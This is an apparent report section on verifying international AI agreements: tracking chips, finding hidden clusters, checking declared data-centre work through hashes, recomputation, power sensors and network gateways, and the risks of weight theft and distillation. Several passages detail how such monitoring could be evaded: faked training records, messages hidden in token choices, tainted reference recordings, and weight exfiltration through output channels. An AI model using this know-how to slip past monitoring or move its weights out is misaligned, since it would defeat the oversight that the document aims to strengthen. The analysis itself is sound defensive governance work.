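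AI chips ship in such large numbers that even small tracking errors would matter. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to two million H100s. If inspectors lost track of 5% of those shipments, they would miss as much computing power as a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

A chip's response time could also show roughly where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with a key that only it holds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives t milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip is at most 100t km away. A chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within five milliseconds is within 500 km of it, and so can't be in China. The check does not identify the building, and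 it works only while the chip is online and its key is secure.

A chip that stops responding may be hidden, switched off or broken, so inspectors would have to see broken chips before removing them from the list. If 5% of two million chips were expected to fail each year and nobody checked, an owner could report 100,000 working chips as scrap. Audits can catch simpler fraud quickly. If 1% of the chips listed for a building are missing, checking 300 serial numbers at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Inspectors would also need to compare the building with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, because a spare room might hold unlisted chips.

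### Why the baseline matters so much

No country has such a baseline for AI chips today. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its worldwide count to the companies that own them, but that its survey of large data centres covers buildings holding only about 15% of the total. They estimate that a more thorough search would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

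Smuggling is the main source of doubt about the size of China's computing stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence in indictments and news investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of what China had bought legally or made. China's legal and domestic stock was therefore about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggled chips, 290,000 to 1.6 million, gives a total stock of about 1.5 to 2.8 million.

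Suppose China declares 1.5 million H100-equivalents, matching the low estimate of its total. Inspectors could find every one and still not know whether the declaration was complete. If the high estimate is right, another 1.3 million are somewhere else, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000.

The gap could exist without a hidden cluster, since smuggled chips tend to be scattered and many probably serve ordinary businesses. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Someone would have to collect many such lots to build a large cluster, which would itself attract attention. But the accounts would have to be correct to within about 5% to rule out a 100,000-chip cluster in China, and to within about 0.5% to rule out one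 of 10,000.

Current estimates are much less precise than that. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of the American company Oracle's chips twice, inflating its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The unit is also imprecise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their rated speeds. Two chips with the same rated speed can perform differently in training if one has slower memory.

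Chinese production adds a smaller uncertainty for now. Huawei's output in 2026 is projected to be under 4% of Nvidia's. That output depends partly on stockpiled and smuggled memory, so an inspector would need to count memory as well as processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made memory. It expects the memory shortage to ease towards 2030 as Chinese production grows, which would make inspections inside China more important.

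An inventory of chips on Chinese soil would also miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. These chips would appear in Malaysia's or Singapore's inventories, so inspectors there would have to ask who was using them.

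Published models may offer a new way to check these accounts. How software distributes a model's random starting weights depends partly on the chip type. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that traces of those weights survive training. Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*, a Bulgarian news report, describes how he reproduced 445 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's initial weights exactly on a Blackwell chip but not on an H100. His method also correctly identified the hardware for 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. Six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips, which those companies can't legally import.

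That is impressive evidence about the type of chip, but it doesn't reveal how many chips a company used or where they were. The companies may have rented Blackwell chips abroad. A government hiding a model wouldn't publish its weights, though investigators could apply the test to a leaked copy.

### Spreading a run over several sites

A government could divide 100,000 chips among ten sites of about 14 MW, or among 100 sites of 1.4 MW that would probably go unnoticed in satellite images. The sites would have difficulty exchanging data fast enough to train a model together. In the simplest method of sharing a run, every site sends the others an update for each weight after every training step, which comes to two terabytes for a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* gives a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits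 per second. At that speed, sending two terabytes would take about three days, and ten thousand steps would take roughly 85 years.

Developers can reduce this burden by compressing the updates or letting each site train independently for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. A government can also lay fast cables. In its other study, Epoch AI outlines a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres before they need such an arrangement. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre, and that Microsoft has signed contracts worth over $10 billion to link its own data centres.

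Training by volunteers over the public internet is much less worrying. Epoch AI finds that the scale of such training is growing about 20-fold a year and that it could technically produce a frontier model, but thinks volunteer projects are unlikely to assemble frontier amounts of compute this decade. That forecast is a poor guide to what a state could do, because a state that already owned the chips could use a few medium-sized sites on its own network without recruiting volunteers or trusting strangers' computers.

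Splitting a project makes each site harder to find but gives searchers more sites to find. Suppose, using invented figures, that they have a 90% chance of finding a single site of 100,000 chips, a 20% chance of finding each site if the chips are split among ten, and a 1% chance if they are split among 100. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding at least one site is 90% with one site, 89% with ten and 63% with 100. In this example, using ten sites barely helps the project avoid detection, and even using 100 leaves a considerable risk. The sites would also share suppliers, staff and cables, so finding one could lead inspectors to the rest. But if searchers can't recognise a certain type of site, they may miss every site of that type.

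*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that distributed training weakens searches for large clusters but leaves whistleblower programmes and chip tracking effective. This supports putting more effort into these two methods than into better overhead imagery.

### The chance of being caught

The most specific recent estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In July 2026 it published *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China put nearly all their chips in data centres that both can inspect. *Additional research for Plan A*, as quoted by a reader in a discussion of it, considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the agreement. It estimates with 80% confidence that the effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that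 both governments act competently. Based on Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips, that is about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The smaller number could complete a 10^26 run in under five months, and the larger in about ten days.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, gives a more reassuring summary, but it offers little reassurance to negotiators who want to limit dual-use capabilities. The forecasters expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, meaning AI good enough to improve itself until its owner can overpower everyone else. Building a model that can break into power grids is a far more modest goal, and 1.5% of today's chips could train a very large model in days.

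The AI Futures Project also puts the chance that a covert project succeeds in its scenario below 10%. To succeed, a project must both stay hidden and progress fast enough, so the figure doesn't imply a 90% chance of detection. For example, if half of such projects stayed hidden and a fifth of those progressed fast enough, the chance of success would be 10%. One reader objects that China might gain just from the US slowing down, even if its covert project never overtook anyone. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

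None of these estimates includes a typical time to detection, which matters at least as much as the eventual chance of detection. Suppose a government spends a year assembling 10,000 chips and then 290 days training a model on them. To have an even chance of finding the project before training ends, searchers need about a 32% chance of finding it each year. If they can detect the site only once training starts, they need about a 58% chance per year. Koopmanschap and Barten do not calculate a yearly rate, but they say nobody can rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

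Governments have to decide how much of this uncertainty they can accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and they couldn't say which number of inspections was enough. The treaty the two sides signed that year did not ban underground tests. A limit on AI could similarly apply only to training runs that need a cluster too large to hide, but smaller runs would then be unrestricted even if they produced dangerous models.

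## Checking what declared data centres do

Even when a cluster is too large to hide, outsiders cannot see what it is computing. Suppose China declares a data centre with 100,000 chips and says it only runs a finished chatbot for paying customers. Inspectors can count the chips, but the racks would look the same if they were training a forbidden model. China would not show the inspectors the model's weights or the customers' messages, and the United States would refuse the same request about a site in Texas.

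Training changes a model's weights every few seconds, while inference leaves them alone, so inspectors could start by checking whether the weights have changed. They can do this without seeing the weights by using a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, the slightest change gives a different one, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. If the owner hands over a hash of the chatbot's weights on the first day, inspectors can check later whether the chips still hold that file.

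### Snapshots and training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an inspection scheme based on hashes. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) At random moments, a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, briefly freezes the chip, copies the weights it holds to the owner's storage, and keeps a hash of the copy for inspectors. The timing must be random because an owner who knew when the next snapshot was due could load innocuous weights just beforehand.

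Every snapshot from a site that only serves customers should match the declared model. If a site is allowed to train, its weights keep changing, so the owner has to account for each snapshot with a record of the training run that produced it. The record contains the training data in order, the settings, the random starting point, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at regular intervals.

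At first, the inspectors receive only hashes of this record. They choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. A computer that both sides trust starts from the first checkpoint in each pair, repeats the training that followed, and compares the result with the second. If the record passes, the same computer can add up the run's operations or test the finished model, and report to the inspectors only whether the run complied with the rules.

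Inspectors also have to examine some chips in person, in case the owner has tampered with the firmware. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and a run uses twice that, passing the limit 30 days before it ends. Those 30 days of computation would occupy about 3,800 of the 100,000 chips at their full rated speed. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the 3,800 will hold at least one snapshot from that period. Examining about 63 randomly chosen chips that month would give inspectors a 90% chance of finding an incriminating snapshot. Shavit puts the total number of chips to inspect at 771 a year.

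Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could carry out the checks worldwide, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. He allowed for the equivalent of 30 million H100s. The current world stock is about 20 million, but it is growing quickly, and the number of chips to examine grows with it.

The weakest part of the scheme is the training record, because an owner might fake it, for example by presenting one long run as several short ones that each supposedly started from scratch. Shavit would require every run to start from random numbers generated by an agreed formula. He would also require owners to hand over a hash of the training data before the run, so that they couldn't invent the data afterwards. But nobody has proved that such records are hard to fake, and researchers have found ways to fool an early method of checking them. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their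 tests secret, as the IAEA does.

### Recomputing a random sample

Inspectors can check inference in a similar way. The data centre logs every request and reply, and gives the inspectors a hash of each entry. They pick entries at random, and the trusted computer runs the declared model on those requests to see whether it gives the same replies. If a share q of the entries is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

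$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

As with missing chips, if 1% of log entries are false, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95). This holds whether the log has a million entries or a billion. Finding a smaller share of false entries takes more checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance when one entry in 1,000 is false.

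Checking a chatbot's reply takes little computing, but checking a segment of training takes much more. If an owner saves 10,000 checkpoints during a run, repeating 299 of the segments between them takes about 3% of the run's computing. Saving 100,000 checkpoints would cut that to about 0.3%. However, each checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up at least two terabytes, so 100,000 of them would need at least 200,000 terabytes of storage.

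Recomputing a reply doesn't always reproduce it exactly. Chips round every sum, and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding, which can lead the model to pick a different token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, reran replies with the same random seed, the number that determines how a model picks among likely tokens, and more than 98% of the tokens matched. That was close enough to detect, within 300 tokens, that a provider had swapped in a compressed copy of the model. Checking also takes less chip time than serving, because a chip can process a finished reply three to five times as fast as it can write one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar method that also covers fine-tuning and tolerates small rounding differences.

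A government could exploit that tolerance, for instance by hiding messages in token choices that inspectors would attribute to rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that inspectors may not need to tolerate any difference. If the owner records the chip type, the software versions and the number of requests the chip was handling at once, a second computer can reproduce the calculation bit for bit. Cankaya did this for four types of Nvidia chip using only ordinary processors, so inspectors wouldn't need identical chips. The method failed for a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, but a treaty could prohibit those programs. The full test used a model with four billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model.

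In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted computer. It proves mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. For now, the method is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about half an hour for each token from a model with 13 billion weights.

### Work missing from the log

A log, like any declaration, can be correct but incomplete. If a data centre secretly trained a model and left it out of the log, every entry would still pass a check.

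Inspectors therefore also have to compare the logged work with what the chips could have done in that time. Suppose the log accounts for 95% of the capacity of the 100,000 chips. The remaining 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which at 4 × 10^14 operations a second each could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 58 days. The owner could plausibly say that those chips were idle, because chatbots have fewer customers at night. The owner could also exaggerate how long the logged work took. If a job needs three hours and the owner logs four, the chips have an hour free for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an open research problem how to estimate the speed at which a job should run on a particular cluster.

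Electricity measurements can show whether chips declared idle were really idle. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and trained a detector on recordings of permitted work only, so that anything unlike that work would raise an alarm. Kimpson then hid 188 bouts of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among customer requests. The detector caught them all, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

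At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip, running a very small model. He also found that an owner can defeat the detector by secretly training a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of reference recordings stopped the detector from noticing one kind of hidden training, without raising extra alarms that might have alerted the inspectors.

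Other researchers have trained detectors on examples of forbidden work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that its detector recognised training with 97% accuracy, even on types of model it had not seen. But it caught only 48 to 88% of cases where the operator diluted a light form of fine-tuning with other work. A second test, which looks for each update to the weights, raised that to at least 98%. Inspectors would benefit from using both approaches, since Kimpson's detector depends on a clean recording and the other methods depend on someone having anticipated the disguise.

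### Taps and speed limits on the network

A hidden model is of little use to its owner while it remains inside the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have designed a gateway that would record everything passing between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. A splitter in each optical cable sends a copy of the traffic to a processor, which computes hashes of it.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the owner stores the traffic itself.
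3. A second splitter lets the owner read everything that goes to the inspectors and confirm that it consists only of hashes.
4. The inspectors later pick some hashes, and the owner has to produce the matching traffic for the trusted computer to check.

An owner could hide data in the timing of messages or in spare fields in their headers, so the gateway also evens out the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together. The gateway would not stop the chips from training a hidden model, but it would make that model hard to send out. The same monitoring would make the weights of permitted models harder to steal. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying a drive out or laying another cable.

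Inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips may exchange data, because training needs much faster connections than inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* works through an example with Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on groups of 128 chips, and every 6.2 seconds each group had to send out its proposed change to every weight. At two bytes per weight, that comes to

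$$\frac{(4.05\times10^{11})\times 2\ \text{bytes}}{6.2\ \text{s}}\approx 131\ \text{gigabytes per second}.$$

A group that serves customers only has to exchange text, which takes about 85 kilobytes per second, 1.5 million times less than training needs. Compressing training updates and sending them less often might reduce training's requirement 10,000-fold, to 13 megabytes per second. A cap of 125 kilobytes per second would still allow text but would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower.

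The cap would inconvenience honest owners. Loading the model with the cap in place would take 75 days, so inspectors would have to lift it occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. Services that produce images or video would need a higher limit. The cap would also not prevent training within a group. At the speed assumed above, 128 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 226 days, and they could fine-tune a finished model for cyber-attacks much sooner.

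### When inference is part of training

Reinforcement learning makes it much harder to distinguish training from inference, because the model's attempts at each task are inference and can take up most of the computing. As post-training accounts for a growing share of developers' compute, more of the work of developing a new model will look the same as running models for customers.

The operator of the data centre in China could therefore truthfully declare that its 100,000 chips perform only inference, while a much smaller site elsewhere uses their output to update a new model. The attempts are text, so they would fit through the bandwidth cap, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that the cap would do little to slow such a project. A current probe would record ordinary inference. Shavit's requirement that owners commit to the training data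 beforehand would also fail, because the data don't exist until the model has produced them.

Hashes would still help somewhat. In reinforcement learning, the chips that produce the attempts need fresh weights regularly, whereas a commercial chatbot may keep the same weights for weeks. A treaty could require every new set of weights to match a registered hash, and inspectors would then notice a site that changed its model every time they lifted the cap. But an owner could avoid detection by using a fixed model to write training examples for a different one, as in distillation.

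In that case, the only differences from serving customers would be who sent the requests and what happened to the replies. The trusted computer could compare a sample of requests with customer accounts without showing anyone the messages, but a government that controlled the company could invent customers. The treaty would also have to count the operations used to produce training data towards a model's total, so inspectors would need to check inference logs as carefully as training records.

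### Equipment that neither side trusts

Shavit's snapshots are only as reliable as the chips that take them. Recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which keeps a program's data secret from the machine's owner and lets the chip prove which program it is running. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers this good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

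New features would face more suspicion. Given Chinese fears of hidden access to Nvidia's chips, Beijing would hardly welcome American firmware that reads a chip's memory. Washington would be just as reluctant to trust Huawei's firmware to report what Chinese companies were doing. Shavit notes that a chipmaker working with the chip's owner could add a back door that switches off the logging. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can inspect the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

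They would therefore put the checks in separate, simpler devices. A device that computes hashes doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could make it together at an older factory where engineers from both sides watched every step. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processors. Each side relies on its own and uses the optical splitters to check what the other side's equipment does.

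Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would go further. James Petrie and colleagues described them in a 2025 report for a British government research agency. A FlexHEG is a secure processor, placed next to an AI chip, that can compare the chip's memory with the declared work or control which other chips it connects to. A sealed case would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. A government might refuse FlexHEGs because they could enforce rules as well as check them. In a crisis, whoever controlled the devices might be able to shut down a rival's data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but a cautious government would probably prefer devices that can only report.

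The trusted computer raises the greatest fear of espionage, because developers would have to load their weights, data and code into it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. It would run only code that both sides had read and release only the results. The inspectors' test questions would also stay secret, so a developer couldn't train the model to pass.

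Inspecting work only after a delay would also reduce the risk, because a developer loses less if a rival sees last year's code. But if inspectors wait six months, a forbidden model could be in use for six months before anyone checks its record.

### What exists in 2026

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and elsewhere, sorts the available methods into six layers. Each layer could provide meaningful evidence of compliance on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once.

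| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip ran | Neither side trusts the other's chips | On sale, but not secure against major powers |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Designs and a small pilot |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other signs of activity | Disguised work and bad reference recordings | Laboratory tests |
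| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty | Needs no new technology |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie well | Needs no new technology |
| National intelligence | Information from spies and intercepted messages | Hard to share or confirm | Possible without an agreement |

The six layers are not fully independent. The taps and the sensors would both probably need a trusted cluster to analyse what they record, and whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on the same employees. A government could therefore weaken four of the six layers by corrupting the cluster and frightening the employees.

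Estimates of how long the equipment would take to develop vary with the method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that most methods would need years of research, but that bandwidth caps and one type of FlexHEG that fits existing chips could be ready in less than two years. Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that a few years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They think separate monitoring devices might take several months to design, build and install, while new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

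Serious work on such checks has barely begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen's method of recomputation on one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing runs racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures. According to Amodo, which would benefit from government funding for such tools, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support work on them.

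Harack reports a more complete demonstration by Anthropic, the British AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. They inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data. Because the three were willing partners, the exercise did not test whether the method would survive an attack by a hostile government.

If an agreement came into force before the verification equipment was ready, it would have to rely on human inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Permanent inspectors and cameras could fill some of the gaps. If doubts remained about what some chips were doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the owner switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is much easier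 to verify than any claim about inference, but it would be very expensive for a company with customers to serve.

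## Copying, theft and release of model weights

Switching off a data centre stops the training there but does not affect copies of a model already held elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because each warhead requires several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, and an owner can notice when a warhead has been stolen. Model weights can be copied exactly at almost no cost while the original stays in place, so the owner may never learn that a copy exists.

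### How small the file is

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A data-centre link that carries 10 gigabits per second can move it in

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}}=800\ \text{seconds},$$

a little over 13 minutes. The model then fits in the memory of two servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. Together they hold 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves 280 for the text the model is working on.

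Sixteen chips can serve a small group of users but not a popular product. If the two servers handle 2,000 tokens per second, they can process about 173 million a day. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, so the two servers could make one or two such attempts a day. Making 1,000 attempts a day would take roughly 9,300 chips, as would serving ten million people who each use 10,000 tokens a day. Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new users a few days after it launched K3 because it lacked computing capacity. Shortages may get worse. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

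A stolen copy is therefore more useful to a hacker with a few chosen targets than to a government that wants to use the model everywhere. Inspectors might find the thousands of chips needed for mass use, but they would almost certainly miss the sixteen chips a hacker would need.

### What a treaty could not undo

If a treaty required a developer to destroy a forbidden model, inspectors could check the file's hash, watch engineers overwrite the drives that hold it, and take the drives away. They would know those copies were gone, but not whether another remained on a backup tape or in a ministry's safe. Searching other computers for the same hash could miss a copy, because changing a single weight changes the hash but leaves the model just as capable.

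Inspectors can account for uranium because it can't be copied. South Africa had dismantled its six nuclear weapons by 1991, and the IAEA later checked its declaration by comparing the enriched uranium it still held with the amount its plants had produced. There is no equivalent total for copies of model weights. The best substitute would be to monitor the training site from the day training begins and record everything that leaves it. That would give inspectors some reason to believe that no copy had left, but only for models trained after the monitoring started.

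A pause in training would also leave existing models in place, and their owners could keep using them for attacks and get more out of them by giving them better tools or more tokens. If the two countries paused today, American developers would keep private models that are well ahead of anything in China. Beijing would probably ask for something in return, but it could not verify a promise to delete those models.

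Keeping a model secret also gets harder as more organisations hold it. Suppose ten companies and agencies each have a 5% chance per year of leaking the same model. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

in one year and 79% over three. To bring the yearly figure down to 5%, each holder would have to cut its own risk to about 0.5%. In practice, the holders' risks are not independent, because many of them use the same software and suppliers. Shared weaknesses lower the chance that any leak happens, for a given risk per holder, but they make it likelier that several holders lose the model at once. One leak is enough to undo the restraint of the other nine.

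### Theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in, so any agreement that gives inspectors or foreign testers copies of the weights would risk similar leaks.

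RAND interviewed more than 30 specialists and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password cracking, staff bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used most of these methods against other targets. One uses a $180 USB cable that gives the attacker full remote control of a computer. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only chips and a description of the model's internal structure, which may be possible to work out from the weights.

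RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with a log of sensitive access |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes copying difficult, even for authorised staff |
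| 4 | Leading state hackers in most of their operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when in use for customers |

American and Chinese developers would need to reach RAND's security level 5 to protect their best models from each other's governments. In 2024 RAND judged that level impossible to reach at the time and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to get there. In May 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of the requirements for data centres, but that doesn't mean anyone meets them, and developers don't publish the level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, a speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. A company that allowed this would fail even RAND's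 level 2.

Companies may be unable to keep weights from their own governments. RAND warns that protection is much harder in a country whose intelligence services are willing to act against organisations on their own soil. A developer there could honestly declare every copy it knew about while its government kept another.

The large size of a weights file helps defenders somewhat. Suppose a site sends its customers a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, and hardware caps its output at that rate. A thief who took over the whole connection would need almost three days to send out a terabyte, and customers would notice that their replies had stopped. The company could also recompute a sample of replies and compare them with what was sent. Work by Karvonen and colleagues suggests that about 98% of tokens should match, so a thief would have to hide the weights in the remaining 2%.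 At one hidden bit per unmatched token, sending a terabyte would take nearly 13 years.

Some specialists RAND consulted considered output limits extremely useful and not very inconvenient, while others thought they would fail and seriously disrupt legitimate use. Which view is right probably depends on what the site sends, since images and video need far more capacity than text. Network limits also can't stop someone from carrying out a drive containing the weights.

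Know-how is harder to protect than weights. In a later report, RAND points out that a company can keep its weights in one place, but its research insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. Someone who steals only the insights would still need a lot of compute to train a model.

Each government has reasons both for and against helping the other improve security. The United States would be safer if Chinese developers could keep dangerous models away from criminals, but better security would also make those developers harder for American intelligence agencies to spy on. China has the same conflict of interest over the security of American developers.

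### Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

A developer can also acquire some of a rival model's abilities by distillation, without stealing its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of doing this to Claude. It estimated that they had used more than 24,000 fake accounts for over 16 million exchanges, including 3.4 million by Moonshot. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so the fake accounts could easily be mistaken for those of busy customers. In April, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began sharing information about such attempts.

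The dispute reached the White House in July, six days after Moonshot launched K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model. He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he objected to covert, large-scale distillation but said that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation.

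The public evidence is mixed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an American AI safety group, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3 learned from text Claude had written, but such text is common on the internet. The finding doesn't show which version of Claude was the source or how Moonshot obtained the text. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who said there was no good evidence of distillation, some of whom pointed to K3's own technical innovations. NDTV quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May, before Fable 5 had been available long enough to copy. Beijing had earlier called such accusations groundless.

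Distillation gives a developer much less than stealing the weights does. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they totalled 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train its largest V4 model. A developer that distils still has to train its own large model, which picks up only the abilities that the questions bring out.

Joint British and American tests of K3 may show this effect. The testers used 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, scored an average of 76.2% and gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases. K3 scored 32.2% and never gained full control. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so training data taken from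 Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. If so, refusing such requests protects the skill from distillation as well as from ordinary misuse. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had used less compute to train it for cyber-attacks.

K3 was still dangerous enough to worry about. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

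A treaty rule against distillation would be difficult to enforce. Collecting a model's answers is legitimate when its owner consents, and inspectors could not tell from the answers alone whether the owner had consented. To establish a violation, they would probably need one company's customer records and the other's training data, and neither company would want to hand them over.

### How far open models trail

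When developers publish a model's weights, others don't need to steal the weights or distill the model. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best private ones.

| Measurement | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general abilities | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general abilities | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber-attack skills | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
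| Epoch AI, cyber-attack skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

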